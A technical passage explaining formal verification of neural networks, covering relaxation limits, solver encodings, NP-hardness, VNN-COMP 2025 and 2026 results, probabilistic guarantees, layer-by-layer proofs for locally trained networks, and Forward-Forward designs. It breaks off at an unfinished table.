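Most verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the network closest to breaking the property, without leaving the allowed range. Suppose the property had been that the output is at most 0.9. If the search starts at $x = 0.3$, it moves to $x = 1$ because the output rises with $x$. The output there is 1, which disproves the property, and anyone can check this by running the network on that input.

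### The limit on relaxing one unit at a time

Linear bounds gave the exact answer in the example, but they often don't. Consider the first hidden layer of the small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang,

$$z_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The largest possible value of $z_1 + z_2$ is 2, which it takes whenever $x_1$ is 1. Suppose we want to prove that it is at most 2.5. Each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are $(x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$ and $(x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$. They add up to $x_1 + 2$, which can be as high as 3, so the proof fails.

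Choosing better lines can't fix this. At the input $(1, 0)$, both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, but each upper line allows an output of 1.5. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −2 to 2, the smallest convex region that contains its graph is the triangle with corners $(-2, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The point $(1, 1.5)$ lies on the triangle's upper edge, so a method that gives each ReLU its own convex region must allow both units to output 1.5 at once, for a total of 3. Tuning the lines can bring a verifier up to this limit, which researchers call the convex relaxation barrier, but not past it.

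One way past this limit is to constrain several units together. In this example, $z_1 + z_2 \le x_1 + 1$ holds at all four corners of the input square. The left side is a convex function and the right side is linear, so the inequality holds throughout the square, and it gives the exact maximum of 2. Constraints like this, which rule out impossible combinations of values, are called cutting planes. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes to its linear bounds, but finding useful cutting planes takes work because a network has a vast number of groups of units to choose from.

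The other way is to split the problem by whether $z_1$ is on or off. If $z_1$ is off, the total is at most 2, which settles that case. If $z_1$ is on, it equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly, but the relaxed bound on the total is still 3, at the input $(1, 1)$. Splitting that case on $z_2$ lowers the bound to 2 in both subcases. The proof needs three cases instead of all four on/off combinations because the verifier doesn't need to split the case where $z_1$ is off.

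### The same problem for a logic solver or an integer program

Some verifiers use general-purpose solvers for part of the work. These solvers search directly for a counterexample, which is a set of values for $x$, $a$, $b$ and $y$ that satisfies the network's equations and makes $y$ greater than 1.5. If none exists, the property holds.

An SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories) combines logical search with arithmetic. It treats each ReLU as a choice between two sets of linear constraints:

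$$(x \ge 0 \text{ and } a = x) \quad \text{or} \quad (x \le 0 \text{ and } a = 0)$$

The solver sets each ReLU to on or off and checks whether the constraints can all hold. If both units are on or both are off, $x$ must be 0, so $y$ is 0. If one is on and the other off, $y$ is at most 1. None of the four combinations allows $y$ to exceed 1.5, so there is no counterexample. On larger problems, the solver also records which partial choices led to a contradiction and avoids repeating them. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, works this way but uses bounds on the network to rule out partial choices early.

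A mixed-integer program represents the same choice with a number $d$ that must be 0 or 1. For the unit $a$ in the example, the constraints are

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge x, \qquad a \le d, \qquad a \le x + 1 - d$$

Setting $d = 1$ forces $a = x$, and setting $d = 0$ forces $a = 0$. Solvers usually begin by letting $d$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that is much easier to solve. The largest possible $a$ is then $(x + 1)/2$, the same upper line as before. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the same relaxation as a bound-propagation verifier and is limited by the same barrier until it splits on $d$ or adds further constraints. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer solving on some smaller networks and gives the solver tight bounds for the intermediate layers.

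### Why the cost can explode

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases to check. Ten of them give up to 1,024 combinations of on and off, and fifty give up to about $10^{15}$. Better algorithms avoid checking most of these cases on many networks, but probably no algorithm can do this on every network.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proposed a proof that the problem is NP-complete. Problems in the class NP have solutions that are quick to check, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest in the class. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the instance's size, and if such a method exists for one of these problems, it exists for all of them. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

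To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and the argument set no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on. With that fixed, the network is linear and the rest of the problem is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, verification therefore takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

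The proof that verification is at least as hard as any problem in NP translates logical formulas into networks. It starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a small group of units outputs 1 if the clause is satisfied, and the network adds up these outputs. The total can equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so checking whether the network can produce that total solves the 3-SAT problem.

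The trouble is that inputs can also take values in between. With every input at 0.5, the three terms of a clause add up to 1.5, and a simple unit that caps the sum at 1 would count the clause as satisfied. Every formula would then seem to have a solution. The 2017 proof included a component meant to reject such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes

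$$\max\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2} - x\right) + \max\left(0,\; x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. It is the two-ReLU network from the start of this section, shifted by a half.

Sälzer and Lange then show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if every constraint in the specification limits only a single input or output. Verification is therefore hard even without depth, and checking a network one layer at a time can still run into the worst case, because a single wide layer can contain it. Smaller pieces do have fewer ReLUs each, which lowers the maximum number of cases per piece.

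### What worst-case hardness means in practice

Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete problems. If they are right, every sound verifier will take impractically long or answer "unknown" on some networks. The result does not show which networks those are, and they may not include the ones people train.

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, has been a standard test since 2017. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive units. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on the test problems and left some unfinished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

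Even networks built to encode 3-SAT aren't necessarily hard to verify. One benchmark translates 100 random formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into networks with one hidden layer. Three verifiers solved all 100 problems in 2025. Another verifier, PyRAT, found a counterexample in all 50 networks that had one, but proved there was none in only 9 of the other 50, which required ruling out every case.

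How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights represent the function. Between 0 and 1, for example, a stable ReLU that outputs $x$ could be replaced by

$$0.5 + \max(0,\; x - 0.5) - \max(0,\; 0.5 - x)$$

The result is identical, but the verifier now has two unstable ReLUs where it had none. Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify in a similar way, by destabilising stable ReLUs without changing the function. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78 percent of the Relusplitter problems and PyRAT solved 35 percent. Two training methods could therefore produce networks that behave the same but differ in how easy they are to verify. A natural comparison would be the number of unstable ReLUs over a given set of inputs.

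### What the 2025 competition measured

The best evidence on how far verifiers scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers group related problems into benchmarks. They run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. Developers must choose their tools' settings before the final test problems become public. The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half the participants, and 9 extended ones chosen by fewer.

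A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong one. Running out of time or answering "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75 percent of its guesses are right. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across benchmarks.

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The results on the regular benchmarks, which had 2,699 problems in total, were:

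| Tool | Main technique | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, tolerant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
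| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 95 percent of the problems. It solved all 1,080 problems from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each, but 92 percent of the rest.

The networks varied enormously in size, and parameter count turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty:

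| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

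VGG-16, the largest network, is an image classifier from 2014. Its problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and a change to one pixel leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. The image generators are also large, but only five numbers vary. The vision transformers are much smaller, yet the winner left over a third of their problems unsolved. Transformers multiply activations together and use other functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude problems that basic linear bounds could prove, so a random sample of images would have given higher success rates.

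The German Aerospace Center's small, locally trained classifiers are well within the size range these tools can handle, so size would not prevent a test of whether they are easier to verify than networks trained with backpropagation. Language models with billions of parameters are far larger than any network in the competition.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs, and some don't attempt a strict proof. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no counterexample. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In the two-ReLU example, trying only the inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would suggest that the output never exceeds 0.5.

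For 2025, the organisers published two sets of results because rounding made some counterexamples break the property on one computer but not on another. The strict check accepted a counterexample only if it worked exactly on the organisers' machine, while the tolerant check allowed a discrepancy of one millionth. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 properties received both answers. NNV lost no points under the strict check and came first on that benchmark, but under the tolerant check 19 of its answers counted as wrong and it came last.

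SoundnessBench tests soundness directly with 50 problems that all have counterexamples, hidden so that ordinary searches tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Both tools still received credit for these false proofs under the strict check and were penalised only under the tolerant one.

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verifier's claim that none exists usually comes without evidence that others can examine. To address this, Kaulen and colleagues suggest requiring verifiers to output proofs as a longer-term goal. A separate, simpler program could then check those proofs.

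### The 2026 results

The July 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94 percent. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark it solved 160 of 200, up from 129. The images are selected at random, so the two years' results are only roughly comparable.

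A newcomer called Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no answers marked wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Like the winner, it combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

Another new tool, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, then tries linear bounds. If neither works, it stops without splitting the problem into cases. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs therefore needed more than simple bounds, though the removal of easy problems from some benchmarks exaggerates the difference.

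A new benchmark used networks from certified training, which optimises the bounds that a verifier can prove and so might be expected to make networks easy to verify. The benchmark's designer chose 60 problems across a range of difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a small tolerance, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool that claimed a proof. Wrong or missing answers remained common, with 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 1 for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes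 its count partly to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

### Trading certainty for scale

Probabilistic methods run the network many times and draw statistical conclusions, without analyzing its internals. This avoids the problem of unstable ReLUs and lets the methods work for networks of almost any size or design, but they give a weaker guarantee.

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from the original one. To classify an image, it adds random noise many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and picks the most frequent class. If that class has probability $p$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is above one half, then the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for every change of total size less than

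$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Intuitively, a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the verifier estimates it from samples. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class. We can then be 99.9 percent confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same class, the radius rises only to 0.95. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.62 covers every change that moves no value by more than about 2.8 steps out of 255.

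The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still be easy to fool. There is also a small chance that a misleading sample made the stated radius too large. Each prediction takes many runs of the network, and noise usually lowers accuracy. The training method affects the guarantee only through how well the network classifies noisy images, so even if local training made layers easier to bound, smoothing would not benefit from it.

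Conformal methods give an even weaker guarantee. They run the network on a random sample of inputs and use the results to predict a range for the next output. If we draw 99 inputs to the two-ReLU network at random and record the largest output, the chance that a hundredth input drawn the same way gives a larger one is at most 1 percent, whatever the network computes. But if the largest output in the sample is 0.98, the property "the output is at most 0.98" is still false, because $x = 1$ gives a larger output. An adversary who can choose the input will pick it. The 1 percent bound is also on an average over possible samples and new inputs, so it doesn't apply to inputs drawn from a different distribution.

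NNV includes a conformal method for networks too large for its star sets, but this method provides only probabilistic guarantees. The competition has no separate category for such answers. A tool that reports that a property holds earns the same 10 points as it would for a proof, unless someone produces a counterexample.

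## Can a network trained layer by layer be proved correct layer by layer?

Researchers have studied how to verify complex systems in pieces for more than four decades. Each piece has a contract that guarantees a property of its outputs whenever its inputs meet a stated assumption. If every piece's guarantee implies the next piece's assumption, the separate proofs combine into one proof about the whole system.

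Layer-local training seems to suit this approach. Each layer already has a written objective, which might serve as its contract. The proofs could then be much smaller. Suppose a network has ten layers with ten unstable ReLUs each. A proof about the whole network may have to cover up to $2^{100}$ on/off combinations, or about $10^{30}$. Ten separate proofs, one for each layer, would cover at most 1,024 combinations each, or 10,240 in total. If engineers later retrained the seventh layer, the proofs for the first six would still hold.

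### How separate proofs join

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write a layered proof as a list of sets. Let $S_0$ contain the inputs that the specification covers. Each later set $S_k$ must contain everything layer $k$ can output when its input comes from $S_{k-1}$:

$$f_k(h) \in S_k \quad \text{for all } h \in S_{k-1}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, L$$

If the last set contains only acceptable outputs, the network meets the specification. Each condition involves a single layer, so different computers can check the conditions at the same time.

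This argument doesn't depend on how the network learned its weights, so it works just as well for networks trained by backpropagation. Locally trained layers still feed into each other when the network runs, so the contract for layer $k$ has to cover every possible output of layer $k-1$.

The hard part is finding the sets. They must be large enough for each condition to hold, and the last set must be small enough to exclude every bad output. Local training would make modular proof easier only if it led to better sets than a verifier can find for an ordinary network.

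### Why a training objective is not a contract

A contract has to hold for every input in a region, whereas a training objective is an average over examples. For correctly labelled examples, the Forward-Forward loss is $\ln(1 + e^{\theta - g})$, which falls as the goodness $g$ rises above the threshold $\theta$. If one layer puts 999 of 1,000 examples 10 above the threshold and the last one 5 below it, its average loss is about 0.0051. If another layer puts all 1,000 examples 5 above the threshold, its average loss is about 0.0067. Training favours the first layer, even though it fails on an example and the second layer doesn't. Neither average covers the inputs between the examples.

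An engineer could still turn the objective into a precise claim, such as "the goodness stays above the threshold for every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of this one". If a verifier proved the claim, it would be a genuine contract. But it might not help to verify the next layer, because Hinton's algorithm removes the goodness from a layer's activations before passing them on.

Methods that attach a classifier to each layer have a similar problem. The natural contract for each layer is that its classifier ranks the right class first throughout the region. This limits the activations only through a few weighted sums, so it allows many combinations that the layer never produces, and the next layer would have to handle all of them correctly. The contract is more useful if the system takes its answer from that layer's classifier, because the proof can then stop there, although the engineer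 has then verified a shorter network.

### What the next layer needs

The two-ReLU network from the previous section shows why a layer's own objective can't determine the right contract. Its second layer adds the hidden units $a$ and $b$. Separate ranges for $a$ and $b$ were too weak to prove that the output is at most 1.5, but the contract $a + b \le 1$ proves it immediately.

Suppose the second layer computes $a - b$ instead. The bounds of 0 and 1 on each of $a$ and $b$ are then enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1, its true maximum, so the contract about the sum is no longer needed. The first layer and its training objective are the same in both cases, because local training gives the first layer no information about what the second computes.

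A contract about goodness, which here is $a^2 + b^2$, would help a little. If $a^2 + b^2$ is at most 1, then $a + b$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which proves a limit of 1.5 but not 1.2. However, Forward-Forward training lowers goodness only for wrongly labelled inputs. It raises goodness for correctly labelled ones, and a lower limit on $a^2 + b^2$ puts no upper limit on $a + b$.

Contracts could also come from the range of activations that a layer produces on the training data. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) proposes this for cases where the provable ranges are too loose. The resulting proof holds only while activations stay within the recorded ranges, so the system needs a monitor that raises a warning when a new input produces activations outside them. The method works for any network whose hidden activations engineers can record, so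 it does not depend on local training.

### Losing precision at every boundary

Even when every contract is true and as tight as possible, a chain of contracts can give a useless result. Consider a network with eight layers of two units each, in which every layer rotates its input by 45 degrees:

$$h_k = \max\left(0,\; R\,(h_{k-1} - c) + c\right), \qquad c = (20, 20)$$

Here $R$ is the rotation. The network adds $c$ to the input at the start and subtracts it at the end. This constant keeps every ReLU's input positive, so no ReLU is unstable and every layer is linear. Eight rotations of 45 degrees make a full turn, so the network returns its input unchanged. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so do both outputs.

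Suppose each contract is a box, meaning a separate range for each unit. The inputs fill a square. After one layer, the square stands on a corner and reaches out to 1.41 in each direction, so the smallest box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original. This box also contains points near its own corners that the network never reaches. The contract for the second layer has to cover those points too, so its box is again 1.41 times as wide. With the constant $c$ left out, the ranges are:

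| Layers so far | True range of each unit | Range from box contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −1.41 to 1.41 | −1.41 to 1.41 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 4 | −1 to 1 | −4 to 4 |
| 8 | −1 to 1 | −16 to 16 |

Choosing smaller boxes does not help. Both units lie between −1 and 1 after two layers, but this does not follow from the box after the first layer. That box contains the point $(1.41, 1.41)$, which the second layer rotates to $(0, 2)$.

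More detailed contracts avoid the problem but need many more limits. In this example, adding limits on the sum and difference of the two units is enough, because these describe the tilted square exactly. A layer with 200 units has 19,900 pairs, so such contracts would need about 80,000 limits, compared with 400 for a box. Rotations by other angles would also need limits on other combinations of units.

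Zonotopes represent any linear layer exactly, including all eight rotations. But they store a multiplier for each pair of unit and unknown, and each unstable ReLU can add another unknown. Checking whether one zonotope fits inside another can also take far more computation than the same check for boxes, which only requires comparing the ends of each range.

A limit on distance from the centre is much simpler. Every point in the starting square is within 1.41 of the centre, and a rotation never changes that distance. The same limit therefore holds after each of the eight layers, so the outputs lie between −1.41 and 1.41. This works because no layer stretches distances, a property that ordinary training doesn't ensure.

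The engineer can also divide the network in different places. Two rotations of 45 degrees make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself, so boxes after every second layer give the exact answer, but each proof then has to cover two layers at once. Local training determines which layers have their own objectives, but the boundaries between those layers are not necessarily good places to divide a proof.

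In real networks, the shape of the contract can greatly affect how many properties are proved. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) ran 750,000 queries on each of several networks to check whether changes to small sets of pixels could alter the predicted class. It passed bounds forward through the layers, first as boxes and then as zonotopes. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial examples, boxes proved 14.4 percent of the queries in 4,298 seconds, while zonotopes proved 58.1 percent in 5,227 seconds.

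On another CIFAR-10 network, trained for provable resistance to altered image patches, verification with boxes proved 98.9 percent and verification with zonotopes proved 97.6 percent. Training can therefore make even simple contracts sufficient. A local objective that rewarded tight bounds might do this for each layer, but none of the local methods described so far includes such an objective.

### Modular proofs of ordinary networks

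*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early method that searches for adversarial examples layer by layer. It makes small changes to the activations at one layer, then repeats the search at deeper layers. The changes at each layer must refine those at the layer before, so that a safe result at the deeper layer implies a safe result at the earlier one.

At every layer, the method still has to check whether the change alters the network's final class, so these checks are not a set of separate contracts. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reports that the method can handle a network as large as VGG-16 but has high computational complexity.

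Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to a real contract. They looked for patterns of active and inactive ReLUs in a hidden layer that always lead to the same output. One test case was an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. They trained a decision tree on inputs with known labels, and it found a pattern at the fifth layer for the advisory "clear of conflict".

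One safety property required the network to give this advisory throughout a region of inputs. Reluplex, an early verifier, took about 31 minutes to prove this for the whole network. The proof in two parts took 7 minutes, 2 to show that every input in the region produced the pattern and 5 to show that the pattern always led to the advisory. But the second part succeeded only after the researchers fixed the state of 48 units in the layer, so the contract described nearly the whole layer.

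For two harder properties, no single pattern was enough. The best one covered 5,276 of 7,618 training inputs in one region and 256 of 441 in the other. The researchers divided each region into many cases and checked them in parallel. For one of these properties, the undivided proof had timed out after 12 hours, while the slowest parallel job took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Dividing a region into cases resembles branch and bound more than a contract between layers. The time savings also matter less now that verifiers are much faster on ACAS Xu networks.

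*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applied contracts to much larger networks. Its tool, CoVeNN, cuts a network into pieces and uses an existing verifier on each. Each contract is a box, which gives a range of values for every unit at a cut. CoVeNN first computes ranges that provably hold. If these are too loose, it searches for the extreme values that the piece actually produces, then tries to prove ranges that are wider than those values but tighter than the first ranges.

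In one of the paper's examples, the provable range for a unit is −5 to 5 and the search finds values from −2 to 2. CoVeNN tries to prove −3 to 3, fails, and uses the verifier's results to choose −4 to 4. That range is narrow enough for the next piece to be proved.

The researchers tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. Combined with the verifier NeuralSAT, it proved 95 of the 140 properties. NeuralSAT alone proved 14 and α,β-CROWN alone proved 11. The gain came mainly from using less memory. On five of the seven networks, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN alone proved nothing because they ran out of memory or time on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In a separate test on networks small enough for both CoVeNN and NeuralSAT, each proved 20 of 30 properties.

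CoVeNN also used at most three pieces, even for a network with 110 layers, rather than giving each layer its own contract. Its rules favour cutting the network late, which loses less precision, and making pieces as large as the verifier can handle. It computes new contracts for each property from the inputs that the property covers, whereas a layer's training objective is the same for every property.

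The most accurate locally trained networks have two to four blocks, so cutting between blocks would give about the right number of cuts. But Duong and colleagues got their results on conventionally trained networks, and there is no evidence yet that a boundary between locally trained blocks is a better place to cut.

### When a network has separable parts

A modular proof would be easier if different parts of a network did different jobs. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define when a classifier can be split this way without changing its decisions. They split it by class, not by layer. Starting from the trained network, they build a smaller one for each class by removing units the class doesn't need. The prediction is the class whose network gives the highest score.

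Their definition, decompositionality, has a condition on behaviour and a condition on structure. The parts together may disagree with the original network on at most 10 percent of inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change can alter the class. The researchers count an input as near a boundary if it is among the 20 percent with the smallest gap between the top two scores. To keep the parts distinct, the structural condition allows any two to share at most half of all the units they use between them, and requires each part to leave out at least 30 percent of the original network.

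A version of the language model BERT passed when sorting DBPedia entries into 14 topics. Its parts disagreed with the original on 5.2 percent of the inputs near a boundary, and the largest overlap between two parts was 36 percent. The same model failed on AG News, which has four topics, with 21.3 percent disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10 in every configuration, because their parts either shared nearly all their units or disagreed with the original too often.

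Lee and colleagues conclude in their abstract that language transformers largely keep their decisions when split, but the evidence is two language tasks, of which only one passed. They acknowledge that the tasks differ in too many ways to explain the different results. They suggest that vision models share features across classes, which makes the classes hard to separate.

Even a pass would have limited use for verification. The researchers measure disagreement on a sample, and a 5.2 percent disagreement means a proof about the parts does not carry over to the original network. To rely on the proof, an engineer would have to deploy the parts instead of the original network. The tests didn't include locally trained networks, so it is unknown whether local training makes networks easier to split.

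### Proofs that the computation was done correctly

Cryptographic proofs do combine layer by layer, but they show that a network was run correctly, not that the network itself is correct. Suppose a company runs a neural network for a customer, who may want evidence that the company used the agreed network and did not alter the output. *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) describes a protocol that lets the customer check this without repeating the whole computation. If the company returns an output that the agreed network would not compute, the check rejects it with a negligible chance of error.

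*NanoZK* (2026) divides this work by layer for language models. The company publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the activations at each boundary. It then produces a proof of about 6.9 kilobytes for each layer, showing that the layer turned one set of activations into the next. Different machines can produce these proofs in parallel. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) merges the layers' proofs into one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation. It follows a random path from an output unit back to the input and tests whether each activation on the path matches the ones that feed it.

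These proofs combine without losing precision because they concern a single run. Each boundary has one exact list of activations, so the contract between two layers is that the lists match. In the rotation example, the proofs would follow one point through eight turns back to where it started, and no box would grow.

For the same reason, these proofs don't show how the network behaves on other inputs or whether its output is right. If the runway classifier misses a runway in fog, a cryptographic proof can show only that the output came from running the network as specified.

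### Reusing proofs

Engineers often have many related questions about the same network, and part of one proof can help with another. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a verifier that stores a region at a middle layer from which it has already proved that the network always reaches the right class. For a new question, the verifier first computes bounds up to that layer. If they fit inside the stored region, it can skip the remaining layers.

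How well this works depends on the training method. Das and colleagues tested stored boxes at the second and third layers. On an MNIST network trained for provable resistance to patches, 87 percent of queries fitted inside a stored box, and verification ran 1.91 times as fast. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial examples, no queries fitted, and the extra checks made verification slower. Among all the networks where reuse failed, the slowdown was up to 14 percent.

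Das and colleagues trace much of the difference to unstable ReLUs. A box that covers many queries must allow for every ReLU that is unstable in any of them, so it becomes too loose to prove anything if different queries make different ReLUs unstable. Their tool samples some queries first and turns reuse off where it is unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy.

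Branch-and-bound verifiers can also reuse earlier work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that the verifier has ruled out, then skips them in narrower queries on the same network, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. When the weights change, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the case splits that worked for the old network and adapts them to the new one.

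Cheng and Yan come closest to what advocates of local training might hope for. They keep the sets $S_1, \dots, S_L$ from the original proof and, after further training, check whether each layer $k$ still maps $S_{k-1}$ into $S_k$. If every layer passes, the property still holds. If only one layer has changed, only that layer needs to be checked.

This works best when the sets have some slack. In one example, the original proof assumes that a unit's value is at most 12. When the range of inputs grows slightly, box bounds give a new maximum of 12.4, which is too high to show that the proof still applies. An exact solver finds that the true maximum is 6.2, so the proof does still apply. A contract with a limit of 6.1 would have failed. Contracts therefore have to be tight enough to prove the property but loose enough to still hold after retraining.

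Cheng and Yan tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera. They kept the convolutional layers fixed, retrained the later layers four times, and verified only those later layers, in two pieces. They set the input bounds for the verified layers from activations recorded on their data, with some margin added. Rechecking took between 4 and 38 percent of the original verification time, counting only the slower of the two parallel checks. In the worst case, the first layer no longer satisfies its contract and verification has to start again.

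Layer-local training fits this method well in one respect. If engineers train the layers one after another, verify the network and then retrain the seventh layer, the first six layers don't change, so their contracts remain valid for the same inputs. Engineers can do the same with backpropagation by freezing the first six layers, but those layers then can't adapt to the new data. Under strict layer-by-layer training, the seventh layer's objective can't change them anyway. The advantage disappears if engineers update all the layers at once.

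The old contracts may also be too weak for the new layers, even though they are still true. In the two-ReLU network, suppose the first layer's contract is that $a$ and $b$ are never negative and add up to at most 1. Engineers then retrain the later layers, which now compute

$$y = 4a - 4\max(0,\; a - b)$$

The output is always 0, because $a$ and $b$ are never both positive. But the contract allows both to be 0.5, which would make the output 2, so the contract is no longer enough to prove that the output is at most 1.5. To finish the proof, the engineers would have to go back to the first layer, which hasn't changed, and prove that its two outputs are never both positive.

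## What is different about checking a Forward-Forward network?

A proof about a network has to bound every operation in it, and some Forward-Forward networks contain operations that ordinary image classifiers don't. Hinton's original design divides each layer's activations by their length and compares ten separate runs, one for each label. The German Aerospace Center's networks avoid most of these operations.

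### The German Aerospace Center's networks

Each layer in Ortiz Torres and colleagues' networks contains batch normalisation, a convolution and a ReLU, and some also contain max pooling. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel, which is one filter's output across the whole image. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The smallest network has four such layers with 50 channels each, according to the team's conference poster.

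They divide each layer's channels into ten equal groups, one per class, so a layer with 50 channels has five for each class. The goodness of class $j$ is the average squared activation over its $S$ channels and all $H \times W$ positions in the image:

$$G_j = \frac{1}{SHW}\sum_{s,h,w} a_{j,s,h,w}^2$$

Training raises the goodness of the correct class relative to the other nine. The groups for the wrong classes replace Hinton's mislabelled images, so the images don't need labels written into them. The layers learn in blocks, with updates that alternate between iterations.

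To classify an image, the network uses only its last two layers. It can feed their activations into a linear output layer, or it can pick the class with the highest goodness. The test errors on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Parameters | Linear readout | Goodness readout |
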